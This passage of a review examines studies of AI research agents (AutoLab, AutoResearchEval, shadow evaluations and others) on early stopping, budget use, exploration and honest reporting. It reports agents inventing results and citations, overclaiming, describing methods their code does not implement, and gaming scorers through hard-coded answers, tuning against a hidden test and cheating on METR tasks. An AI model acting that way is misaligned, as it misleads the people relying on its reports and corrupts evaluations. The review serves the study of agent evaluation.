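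More time didn't help here either, and scores levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute this to the agent losing track of its work as the record of the run grew longer. Resuming the best run for each paper with another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the results, and the agent spent much of the extra time retrying things.

Two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, completed 43% and 63% of the smaller tasks. The comparison with GPT-5 isn't fair, because both agents had twice the time and money and used a different scaffold.

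### AutoLab: tasks that reward persistence

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to test whether agents stop too early or waste their time budget. Each of the 36 tasks starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Fifteen tasks are about making ordinary software faster, ten are puzzles such as sorting 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, seven are about training or running AI models, and four are about programming graphics processors. The agent can test its program as often as it likes, but the final score comes from hidden tests. Xu and colleagues ran each of 17 models three times on every task, using the same scaffold throughout.

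Most tasks that measure speed use this formula, where B is the starting program's running time, R is the time of a solution written by a human expert, and m is the time the agent achieves:

score = ½ × log(B/m) / log(B/R)

Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. An agent that doesn't improve on the starting program gets 0, and one that matches the expert gets 0.5. In one task, the agent has to speed up a standard component of language models. The starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the expert's takes 100. Each time the agent halves the running time, it gains about 0.17 points, whether it goes from 750 to 375 or from 50 to 25. An agent that stops after its first speed-up therefore gives up most of the available points. For many other tasks, Xu and colleagues use a simpler formula, (B − m)/(B − R), which gives an agent the full 1.0 for matching the expert.

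On this speed task, Opus 4.6 cut the time to 18 milliseconds in its best run, after 44 rounds of changing and testing the program over about 40 minutes. xAI's Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and ended early. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent most of its time on long stretches of reasoning between commands. It ran out of time and left a worse version than one it had made earlier.

The table shows the overall results for the models whose habits Xu and colleagues describe.

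| Model | Average score | Average of best run per task | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | Keeps testing and revising (median 57 steps) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.50 | 0.59 | Short runs (median 12 steps) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.51 | Often runs out of time |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.53 | Often submits after little exploration |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 | Often submits after little exploration |
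| Hunyuan 3 preview (Tencent) | 0.31 | 0.45 | Often runs out of time |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.27 | 0.39 | Often runs out of time |

GPT-5.4 solved nearly every CORE-Bench task in Codex, but a model that is good at engineering can still do badly when it has to choose its own stopping point.

Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts success better than the quality of an agent's first attempt. They measure persistence as a model's average number of steps and its average run time, and plot each against the model's average score. They describe a clear positive correlation but don't give a coefficient. The plots have one point per model, so at most 17, and Opus 4.6 lies far from the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with very short runs. A better model may also take more steps because it has more ideas worth trying, so the steps themselves may contribute less to its score than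 the plots suggest. Comparing long and short runs by the same model would be a better test.

The eleven main models left at least a quarter of their time unused, by a rough estimate from the published budgets. The seven tasks about AI models allow 46 hours in total, and each of the other 29 allows at least two, so one pass through the benchmark allows at least 104 hours. With three passes each, the models could have used at least 3,400 hours, but the evaluation took 2,544. Leaving time unused was sometimes reasonable, because an agent that has already reached the top score has no reason to continue.

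### The runs that scored zero

About a quarter of the main models' runs, 302 of 1,188, scored zero. Xu and colleagues read all 302 and sorted them into four groups. In the first, the agent never submitted a final solution before its time ran out. In the second, it submitted something that earned no points. In the third, it broke one of the task's rules, for example by using a forbidden software function. In the fourth, something outside the agent's control failed, such as a server.

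DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 preview and Qwen 3.6 Plus often fell into the first group. In extreme cases, some models with openly published weights reasoned for so long that they ran out of time after a handful of actions. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did this in all three attempts at a puzzle about rewriting a short program for a simulated processor, taking between 2 and 11 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks on the same puzzle. DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions in 9 of its 12 runs on the graphics-processor tasks and averaged zero on them. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain that score, since the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.24.

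The time limit also includes the time a company's servers take to generate the model's text, and the models ran on several different services. Some timeouts may therefore reflect slow servers.

These 302 runs are much less informative about stopping early. The second group includes both agents that gave up without improving the program and agents that worked hard and got the wrong answer. An agent that makes one small improvement and stops gets a positive score, so it isn't in the sample. Xu and colleagues say that GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration, but don't give a rate.

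### Newer versions of the same model

AutoLab also allows a direct comparison over time, because Xu and colleagues ran two successive versions of each of four models on the same tasks in the same scaffold.

| Model family | Older version | Newer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | V2 Pro: 0.37 | V2.5 Pro: 0.45 | +0.08 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | K2.5: 0.40 | K2.6: 0.46 | +0.06 |
| MiniMax | M2.5: 0.24 | M2.7: 0.27 | +0.03 |
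| Qwen (Alibaba) | 3.5 Plus: 0.37 | 3.6 Plus: 0.27 | −0.10 |

Scores on a single task vary a lot from run to run, but each of these averages covers 108 runs. Chance alone would typically change the difference between two versions by only 0.02 or 0.03. MiMo's improvement and Qwen's decline are therefore probably real, at least on these tasks, but MiniMax's improvement could be noise.

These scores can change for many reasons besides persistence. Qwen 3.6 Plus often ran out of time, and it averaged zero on the GPU tasks, down from 0.25 for the older version. The newer version may reason for longer before it acts, but this is a guess because Xu and colleagues don't report how often the older version ran out of time. The comparison also covers only Chinese models, and the versions came out close together.

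The scaffold can matter more than the model version. Xu and colleagues reran four models on 25 of the tasks in two other scaffolds. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a lightweight scaffold and 0.64 in one with instructions to keep optimising and not to submit at the first success. GPT-5.4 did best in the lightweight scaffold, scoring 0.50, compared with about 0.40 on the same tasks in the standard one. With the instructions to persist, it scored slightly lower than in the standard scaffold. Its low rank in the main results is therefore partly due to the scaffold, and stopping early may not fully explain the rest.

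### Six days and $3,000

In all of these tests, the agent had at most a day and a half. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000, and the logs record how it used them.

The agents left most of their money unspent, using just over a third of the $3,000 in the personas project and about 40% in the alarm project. Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use what remained, and the logs show that they often checked their budgets. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after the reviewing program it had set up rejected the paper again.

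The agents used most of their time. The alarm agent finished three and a half hours before the first deadline, which was set at five days. Given a sixth day, it worked until two hours before the new deadline and submitted a paper that its own reviewer still rated "Weak Reject". The personas agent used the extra day to test a new method for nine hours on three graphics processors. The method failed, and the agent recorded the result and stopped. Both agents stopped too early, but this failure is much milder than that of an agent in 2025 that claimed to have replicated a whole paper when it hadn't.

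GPT-5.6 Sol did the opposite in its run on the alarm question, spending the entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of that time trying out hypotheses and began testing its best candidate on a larger scale only when most of the money was gone. That left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, enough for a couple of drafts.

Spread evenly over six days, $3,000 is about $21 an hour. In the alarm project, Opus 4.8 spent roughly $8 an hour and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly $60. The models alone can't account for the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex at a setting that uses several copies of the model at once, which costs more. Kirgis and colleagues had also placed it in a loop that restarted it whenever it stopped with budget left. Without that loop, it might have left money unspent too.

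### One failure or two?

Kirgis and colleagues treat unspent and exhausted budgets as the same weakness, poor awareness of resources, and Xu and colleagues similarly describe a lack of time awareness. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this is because models learn from text written by people, who take days to revise a paper. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it doesn't seem to recognise this. An agent that misjudges what an hour or $100 can achieve could easily do too little or too much. In ResearchGym, GPT-5 cancelled some jobs too soon and waited too long for others, which fits this explanation.

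But a poor sense of time doesn't explain every case. Opus 4.8 had access to its remaining money and time, and its own reviewer had rated the paper as not good enough. It seems to have found no next step worth spending more of its budget on. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central flaws. On the graphics-processor tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran into trouble before it got to weighing next steps. It spent nearly all its time on a few very long stretches of reasoning, with little chance to check its progress in between.

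Premature stopping and exhausted budgets also need different remedies. Preventing an agent from stopping helps only if it has something useful left to do. o1 gained a lot when it could no longer quit, but then hardly improved over the following day. Preventing stopping does nothing for an agent that runs out of time before submitting, which needs to reason in shorter stretches or save a usable version early. It therefore makes sense to count the two as separate failures, even if a poor sense of time contributes to both. Some agents may also stop early because they have run out of ideas, which is a different failure.

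Premature stopping doesn't seem to depend much on a model's age or general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, was the only model in PaperBench that didn't frequently stop early, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persistent in AutoLab. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.4 both tended to quit early, and GPT-5.5 had to be prompted to continue whenever it stopped in PostTrainBench. This suggests that how a developer trains its models matters a good deal, which would make premature stopping easier to fix than a lack of general ability. The evidence comes from only a few models in different scaffolds, though, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also stopped with money left.

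Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations on a larger set of papers, with models including Claude Opus 5. Running one of these models on the same question with the same amount of money, both with and without the loop that restarts it, would show whether the model or the loop determines how the budget runs out.

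## Do agents report their results more truthfully?

Agents on the strongest models of 2026 rarely invent results, while several weaker models from the same year do so many times more often, which suggests that fabrication is fading. Milder overclaiming shows no such pattern. In a study of 800 complete research runs, most runs by each of eight models ended in a report that exaggerated its findings or left out what had gone wrong. Agents on 2026 models also still game scorers, meaning they raise a score without doing the work it is meant to measure. Each study below describes agents at roughly one date, so the studies are better evidence of which problems remain than of how fast any of them is fading.

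### Four attempts to write a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to use 2025 models to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper with little human help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the results, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the text in Claude Code. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

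The agents consistently reported success after experiments that had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra trace this partly to the evaluating agent relying on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs, which carried the coding agent's optimism over to the next stage. Claude Code made things worse at the writing stage, where it would describe the work as the first ever in its field, or as "seminal", whatever the results were.

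Even the successful attempt had this problem. It aimed to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much their meanings differ. Some of the outputs were plainly broken and some results were not statistically significant, but the agents didn't flag this until a person stepped in. The first draft still stressed the positive side, and people had to work with Claude Code to tone it down.

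The agents did not always hide failure, though. When the detection method didn't work, the revision agent turned the project into a study of why the method fails, and the published paper reports that it missed 85–98% of jailbreaks. The evaluating agent also caught serious problems in two of the failed attempts. In one, the coding agent ran into time limits and replaced the idea's central planning algorithm with a simpler standard one, but kept the original name. The evaluating agent pointed out that the name no longer fitted. In the other, the code passed zeros to a learning algorithm instead of the real rewards. The resulting baseline performed 95% below its published level, and the evaluating agent declared the comparison invalid.

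Trehan and Chopra suspect that models overstate their results because training rewards them for being agreeable, but they didn't test this. Their account shows that false claims of success were conspicuous in agents built on 2025 models, as they were in PaperBench, where several models claimed to have finished replications that they hadn't. Trehan and Chopra stopped most of the failing experiments themselves and didn't count the failures, so their account gives no rate to compare with later agents.

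### Eight agents and a hundred questions

The study by Fei and colleagues gives rates, though only for 2026. Its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, turns published papers into research tasks. The agent is told what the field believed before the paper and what problem remained open, but not how the researchers tackled it or what they found. Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 papers and discarded those that needed laboratory work or non-public data, and those whose question a single lookup could answer. They ended up with 100 tasks in seven fields, including physics, biology and geophysics.

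Each of the eight agents attempted every task once, with four hours, a graphics processor and, for the 70 open-ended tasks, web search. The instructions for the open-ended tasks told the agent to state in advance what result would prove its hypothesis wrong, never to make up a plausible-looking number, and to cite only sources it had opened. The agent then had to write a paper and add a review of it, written as a sceptical referee.

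Another agent, running on Claude Opus 5, judged the 800 trajectories with access to each run's files. It had to support every issue it raised with evidence such as a log line, a file name or an exact value. In a separate pass, a model assigned each issue to one of the 45 failure patterns, or to none. Each pattern counts at most once per run.

The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on individual patterns, with a kappa of 0.75. The three experts reached 0.85 with each other after five rounds of sharpening the definitions. But Fei and colleagues don't break the judge's agreement down by pattern, so its accuracy on overclaiming is unknown.

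They sort the 45 patterns into four root causes.

| Root cause | What goes wrong | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific integrity | The agent uses an unsound method to get a result, or hides what went wrong | 33.5% |
| Grounding | Claims don't match the code, data, logs or sources | 31.0% |
| Cognitive depth | The agent searches too little, criticises itself weakly or sticks to a bad plan | 27.6% |
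| Engineering | Code crashes, commands fail or files are unusable | 7.9% |

The two groups that most directly concern truthful reporting make up nearly two thirds of the instances. These shares depend on how finely the scheme divides each group, but engineering has 7 of the 45 patterns (16%) and only 8% of the instances, so the scheme's divisions don't explain its low share.

### Invented results and sources

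The next table shows how often six of these patterns occurred. Every model attempted 100 tasks, so each figure is both a count and a percentage. The first three columns cover fabrication and the others cover claims that the agent's files don't support.

| Model | Invented results | Invented steps or citations | Invented or untraceable sources | Overclaiming | Code differs from described method | Claims not traceable to code or logs |
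|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 14 | 17 | 86 | 63 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 27 | 19 | 77 | 74 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 6 | 22 | 13 | 72 | 70 | 51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 66 | 61 | 69 | 54 | 66 |
| MiniMax M3 | 19 | 42 | 23 | 81 | 75 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 58 | 37 | 88 | 72 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 39 | 16 | 72 | 82 | 68 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36 | 44 | 25 | 80 | 87 | 77 |
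| All eight | 15.6% | 39.0% | 26.4% | 78.1% | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Qwen3.7-Max invented results in twelve times as many runs as either Claude model. All three ran in Claude Code, so the gap isn't due to the scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max also failed to deliver usable files in 54 runs, more than any other model. A model can't invent results in a run that stops before the analysis, so Qwen3.7-Max probably invented results at a higher rate in the runs that reached the analysis than across all its runs.

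In one run, MiniMax M3 was combining the results of several growth trials. The tool it used to read one study returned a message that the numbers were in images it couldn't read. The agent then filled in average weight gains from assumed starting values and reported combined effect sizes with confidence intervals. It labelled this step a "reconstruction" in its code, so it partly disclosed what it had done. But nobody had measured the numbers it filled in, and the confidence intervals made the results look precise.

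The strongest models also do well at avoiding invented steps and citations, but they are far from perfect. Of Opus 4.8's 100 runs, 3 had invented results, 14 had invented steps or citations, and 17 had invented or untraceable sources. These categories can overlap, so between 17 and 34 runs had at least one of these problems. The last category includes real data whose origin nobody can trace.

A model can also commit one kind of fabrication rarely and another often. GPT-5 mini invented results in 6 runs but invented steps or citations in 66.

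The judge runs on an Anthropic model, and the two Anthropic models have the fewest invented results. Simple favouritism probably doesn't explain this, because the same judge found more overclaiming in Opus 4.8 than in any other model except Gemini 3.5 Flash. Fei and colleagues attribute the differences in fabrication to differences in capability. If they are right, fabrication should keep declining as models improve. But differences in how developers train their models could produce the same pattern, and a test of eight models at one date isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

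### Claims that go further than the evidence

Fei and colleagues define "overclaiming" narrowly as exaggerating findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts. The judge found this in 78.1% of runs, and a milder or more doubtful case in another 8.4%. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two programs that detect objects in images. They scored 0.015 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so neither was usable, but the agent's report advertised a 9.8-fold improvement.

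In 72.1% of runs, the agent's code did something different from the method it described. Gemini 3.5 Flash claimed to have used an advanced set of equations for the gravitational waves from merging objects, but its code replaced the central calculation with a short hand-written formula, so the effect it reported came from the coefficients it had picked. Claude Code did much the same in the 2025 attempt, when it replaced the planning algorithm but kept the original name.

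Many claims had no source in the run. GPT-5 mini, for instance, reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network roughly halved its energy use, to 596 picojoules. Its results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules for that network, the same as before the connections were removed. The agent had apparently halved the number while writing the report.

Fei and colleagues argue that better models are unlikely to fix such errors, because the agent already has the file that contradicts its claim and is able to compare the two, but nothing in the process makes it do so. This is plausible, but the study didn't test whether forcing the comparison would help. The argument also leaves open why a more capable model wouldn't start making the comparison unprompted.

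The table partly supports their view. Opus 4.8 overclaimed in 86 runs, the second-highest figure, but its code failed to match its description in only 63, fewer than for most of the other models. Across the eight systems, mismatches between code and method range from 54 runs to 87. With 100 runs per model, that spread is much wider than chance would produce, so Fei and colleagues go too far in saying that unsupported claims occur at nearly the same rate in all eight.

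GPT-5 mini has the lowest figures for both overclaiming and mismatched code, but it stopped too early in 44 runs, the most of any model. Some of those runs probably never produced a report in which it could overclaim, so its low figures don't show that it is the most honest of the eight models.

The judge's instructions are a bigger problem for these figures because they called for 25 to 40 separate issues in every run. If the judge listed too few, a checking program sent the analysis back and required at least five more issues than before. The program normally also required at least three issues from the writing stage, for which the scheme has only four patterns: overclaiming, leaving out critical limitations, claims that don't trace back to the code, and invented steps or citations. The average run ended up with 2.4 of these four patterns.

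The judge had to find three faults in every report, so it would find three even in a good one. It had to support each fault with evidence, and human experts agreed with about 85% of the patterns it marked. But the experts used the same rubric, so they may also have counted minor exaggerations. The 78.1% is best read as the share of reports in which a determined critic can find an exaggeration.

The quota also makes models look more alike than they are, because each analysis has to contain a similar number of faults. Total instances per run vary only from about 14 for Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen3.7-Max. The quota therefore casts more doubt on the claim that all eight systems overclaim equally than on the claim that overclaiming is common. Fabrication rates still differ widely between models, so the judge could detect large differences despite the quota.

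A grader that reads only the report would miss much of this. In a history study, DeepSeek V4 Pro described an extra check for which it said it had catalogued 30 items from one text and 14 from another. Its code had no such catalogue, only about ten scores per text that the model had assigned. A language model that graded the result without comparing it to the code gave it full marks.

### Agents that withdrew their own claims

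The shadow evaluations seem to contradict all this. Kirgis and colleagues read the model's raw output and all the code the agents committed, and found no significant reward hacking. They were surprised that the agents instead tended to start with marketable claims and give them up for negative results.

In the personas project, the agent tested a competing method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the alarm project, a replication on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics, found an error and kept the negative result. The agents also provided code for reproducing every number in their papers.

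Both studies tested Opus 4.8, so the difference isn't due to the model. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because if Opus 4.8 overclaims in 86% of runs, two runs would both be free of overclaiming only about 2% of the time. The two studies must have counted different things.

Kirgis and colleagues define reward hacking as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. An agent can avoid this and still draw a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. The alarm agent did so when it concluded that no signal from inside the model could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Fei and colleagues' judge found conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments in 80 of Opus 4.8's 100 runs. Some collaborators on the shadow evaluations thought settling early on a negative result was itself similar to reward hacking.

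The studies agree quite well on narrower forms of dishonesty. Fei and colleagues found invented results in 3% of Opus 4.8's runs, and at that rate there is a 94% chance of seeing none in two runs. Their overclaiming figure is harder to compare because it combines exaggeration with concealment, so it doesn't show how often an agent hid something.

The two studies also judged their runs differently. Kirgis and colleagues looked for one kind of misconduct in a few runs and could conclude that there was none, while the judge in the larger study had to list many faults for every run.

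Instructions probably mattered too. The agents in the shadow evaluations could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, and to outside reviewing programs. Over many rounds of review, they answered criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The agents in the larger study had four hours and reviewed their own report at the end. They were told to give a one-sentence finding that resolved the open question, which invites a firm conclusion, but also to hedge if the evidence was weak.

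Caveats don't guarantee that a reader gets an accurate picture. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought it was so heavily hedged that it was often hard to see what the agent had done and found. In their final reports, both agents also cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient of the outside reviewing programs, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The other reviewers were far more critical.

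The subject matter made honest reporting easier in the shadow evaluations. Both questions were about machine learning, where an agent can run real experiments on real models. In many of the other study's tasks, the agent had no suitable data and built a simulation. In 69% of runs, the judge found that the agent had tested its idea on its own synthetic data or relied on some other shortcut. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, simulated 400 farmers to compare private buyers with cooperatives. It set payment reliability to 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, so the cooperatives were bound to look better. The agent reported the simulation accurately and acknowledged that its assumptions had produced the gap, but its results are not evidence about real farmers.

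Together, the two studies suggest that Opus 4.8 seldom makes up results but often concludes more than it has shown. That is probably an improvement on the agents of 2025, which declared success on broken experiments. The comparison is loose, though, because Trehan and Chopra used different models on different tasks and didn't count anything.

### Gaming the score

An agent can game a scorer only when a task has a score, and 30 of the 100 tasks in AutoResearchEval have an explicit one. The judge found gaming, leaked test data or cherry-picked results in 81 of the 800 runs, about 10%. The eight agents made 240 attempts at the scored tasks, so if all 81 cases were among them, the rate on those tasks would be 34%. The true rate is lower, since an agent can also cherry-pick results on an open-ended task.

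Gemini 3.5 Flash had the most cases, with 17, and GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.7-Max had the fewest, with 2 and 3. Those two models also failed most often to deliver usable files. As with the shortcuts in CORE-Bench, an agent has to be fairly competent before it can game a score.

One task asked the agent to learn from examples how to solve a family of equations. The task's README gave the sine of πx as an exact solution to one of them. The agent submitted that formula without fitting a model or reading the training data, and its error was close to zero. It had checked the mathematics properly, but hadn't done the task of learning from data.

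An agent can game its scorer and still report honestly what it did. On a task about correcting errors in quantum computers, an agent had to search for the best of many possible configurations. The program it submitted returned a stored answer by default and ran the search only if someone turned on a setting, which the grader never did. The agent described this openly in its code comments, so anyone who read them would not have been deceived, but the score no longer measured what the program could do.

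It isn't always clear what counts as gaming. GLM-5.2 built legitimate classifiers for a third task, then queried the scoring service 128 times to find the cut-off values that scored best on the hidden test. The judge accepted the run as valid but recorded the tuning as a violation because it inflated the agent's lead over the best published result.

METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much such behaviour can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider these figures robust. It fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, so reclassifying runs on the longest tasks can probably shift the estimate a great deal.

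GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on tasks that mattered for the estimate that the estimate is nearly meaningless without a decision about how to treat those runs. One model's figures can't show whether cheating has become more common. A comparison of model generations has to make the same decision for each generation, or some of the apparent progress may come from better cheating.

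## Do agents explore more widely and abandon dead ends?

No published study seems to have measured exploration in successive model generations on the same tasks, so there is no direct comparison showing whether agents explore better than they did in 2024. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that agents can usually think of several reasonable ideas at the start, but they often drop the most ambitious ones after a weak test and rarely start over when a whole project is failing.

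### How many different ideas an agent starts with

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025), a study mostly by Meta researchers, examines how varied an agent's ideas are and whether variety helps. It analyses 11,000 runs on MLE-bench's Kaggle competitions, which took 264,000 hours of processor time. The runs used six models from 2025 in two scaffolds, AIDE and AIRA, which both have the model draft up to five solutions to a competition, then repair and improve them.

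For each of these drafts, the researchers recorded which kind of machine-learning model the agent planned to train, such as decision trees or a neural network for images. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agent's choices, a standard measure of how spread out a set of choices is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of drafts that use kind i. An agent that always picks the same kind scores 0, one that picks two kinds equally often scores 1, and one that picks four equally often scores 2.

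This measure seems to pool the drafts from all the competitions, so an agent that considers only one kind of model for each competition, but a different kind for images than for tables, would look varied. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore also counted how many kinds the agent tried in its first five drafts for a single competition. The three stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and two open-weight models, averaged 3.5 kinds. The three weaker ones, Llama 4 Maverick, Devstral and CWM, averaged 2.8.

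The scaffold also affected how widely agents explored. With o3 in AIDE, two kinds of model accounted for 70% of the drafts. With o3 in AIRA, whose prompts ask for variety, four kinds accounted for 68%.

Agents with more varied drafts won more medals, but this correlation alone can't show that variety was the cause. The models fell into two clusters, a strong group with varied ideas and a weak group with less varied ones, and strong models also write better code.

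### An experiment that reduced variety

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore changed the variety of ideas and kept the model the same. They used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, in two versions of AIRA that search in different ways. AIRA normally encourages variety by showing the model its earlier drafts, telling it to try something different, and asking for simple solutions first and complex ones later. The modified prompt still showed the earlier drafts but asked for similar ideas, and it no longer asked for increasing complexity. The agents attempted 22 competitions ten times each.

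The modified prompt reduced the variety of models the agent tried. The share of competitions on which the agent tried at most two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one version of AIRA and 8.4 in the other, or about 15 and 18 fewer medals in 220 attempts.

About half of this drop came from two competitions, both about converting written text into the words a person would say aloud. The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to use T5, a Google language model, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Variety helped in these competitions because agents couldn't get some of their code to run, so the benefit should shrink as agents get better at engineering, as they have since 2025. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect ideas to matter more in future for a different reason, which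 is that good ideas let a capable agent search a problem efficiently, but they say this is hard to test while agents still fail at implementation.

The experiment also only lowered variety from its normal level, so it doesn't show that raising it would win more medals, although the researchers describe their result that way.

Other evidence on variety is mixed. In *FML-bench* (2025), scaffolds that explored more widely tended to score higher when they ran on the same model, but variety was not decisive when different models ran in the same scaffold. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 basic machine-learning research tasks and found no significant link between an agent's final score and the variety of its solutions. Agents scored higher if they improved quickly at the start and kept searching in a consistent direction. Always building on the best solution so far tended to work well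 on tasks with many possible improvements, while broader search tended to work better where improvements were rare.

Good ideas also don't help an agent that can't carry them out. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), giving GPT-4o agents ideas from leading papers and top competitors' reports did not consistently improve their scores.

Varied ideas are not necessarily original, since five textbook methods can be very different from each other. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several systems that propose research ideas. The AI Scientist, running on GPT-5.4, produced the least original ideas, although the systems built to carry out whole studies produced the most feasible ones.

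### Forty-two hours planned, five used

A lack of starting ideas was not the problem in the shadow evaluations, in which Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to their own early approaches.

The agent in the personas project planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for exploration. It quickly tested the first method, got some basic positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The paper's main claim was going to be that training a trait into a model also changes behaviour the training didn't cover. The agent also dropped that claim after an early test found no such effect. It then spent far more computing power on the negative result, repeating the experiment on models of several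 sizes and from two developers.

The agent in the alarm project considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left before its original deadline but never changed its approach again. It wrote a paper arguing that no signal from inside the model could show when the model had become less accurate. It had committed to this conclusion 40 hours ahead of its own schedule, even though Kirgis and colleagues had set a minimum exploration period to prevent early commitment.

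### Why the weakest idea survived

Kirgis and colleagues report that in both projects, the agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis and tested it on a small or artificial dataset. When the test found nothing, the agent dropped the hypothesis and tested a less ambitious one in the same way. It ended up with the weakest claim on its list. David Africa, who reviewed the personas project, noted that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

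Small tests cause this because they often miss real effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an idea works but a small test has only a 30% chance of showing it. An agent that runs the test once and moves on will throw away a good idea 70% of the time. If it has three good ideas, it will throw away all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Each failed test also looks like evidence that nothing works, however weak the test was, so weak testing pushes an agent towards a negative paper.

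In the personas project, this is probably why the agent's main hypothesis failed. The agent trained models on small datasets of text that it had written itself or generated with a model. Africa thought these datasets were largely why the agent failed to produce harmful behaviour in the trained models, though such behaviour is difficult to produce even with good data.

The alarm project is less clear-cut. The agent artificially altered real tables of data to imitate change over time, and only its final experiments used data that had really changed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, wrote that in his own experience the signals the agent tested don't work. The agent may well have been right to reject them despite its poor tests, but it was wrong to stop looking at that point.

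### Small corrections, no fresh start

Agents can backtrack by abandoning a step that isn't working, or by abandoning the whole approach and exploring again. They have probably become better at abandoning failing steps since 2024. In METR's small samples of failed runs, GPT-4 often repeated an action that had just failed, and o1 rarely did. Opus 4.8 went well beyond that, rerunning experiments, adding checks in response to criticism and giving up claims that its own results contradicted.

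But neither agent abandoned its whole approach, even as reviews repeatedly rejected the paper. Each could have started over by launching a copy of itself with no memory of the failed attempts. Both routinely used such copies for other work but rarely to start over.

The task may be part of the reason, since Kirgis and colleagues required the agents to produce a paper and gave them no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing. A paper about negative results was the obvious way for an agent without a working method to meet that requirement. This explains why the alarm agent eventually wrote one, but not why it stopped looking for alternatives on the first day of a five-day project.

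Kirgis and colleagues think a human researcher might have backtracked earlier, but nobody gave a person the same question, budget and deadline, and the original authors had much longer. The evaluation therefore shows that the agents didn't start over when they had time to, but not how often human researchers would have under the same limits.

The team also disagreed about the cause. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into their early beliefs, were too short-sighted, or couldn't see new uses for familiar tools. The logs of a few runs aren't enough to tell who is right, because an agent that stops proposing new approaches looks the same in each case.

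GPT-5.6 Sol explored the alarm question for much longer. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and found a dataset that had changed for real reasons, which Opus 4.8 had hardly used. But its tests were still too small, partly because the long exploration left little money for them, and it ended with a negative finding and no new contribution. This was one run in a different scaffold, so the longer exploration may be due to the model, the scaffold or chance. Either way, trying more hypotheses didn't help much without better tests of each one.

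### Polishing a part already won

Agents can also miss the best next step when a task has a clear score and the choice requires only arithmetic. Fei and colleagues describe a run on a six-part task. In each part, the agent had to infer a system's hidden physical properties from data on its behavior. A part's score was above zero if the agent beat a reference result and below zero if it did worse, and the overall score was the mean of the six.

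After four attempts, the scores were +0.93, +0.50, +0.50, +0.38, −2.38 and −12.1. The mean was therefore:

(0.93 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.38 − 2.38 − 12.1) / 6 ≈ −2.03

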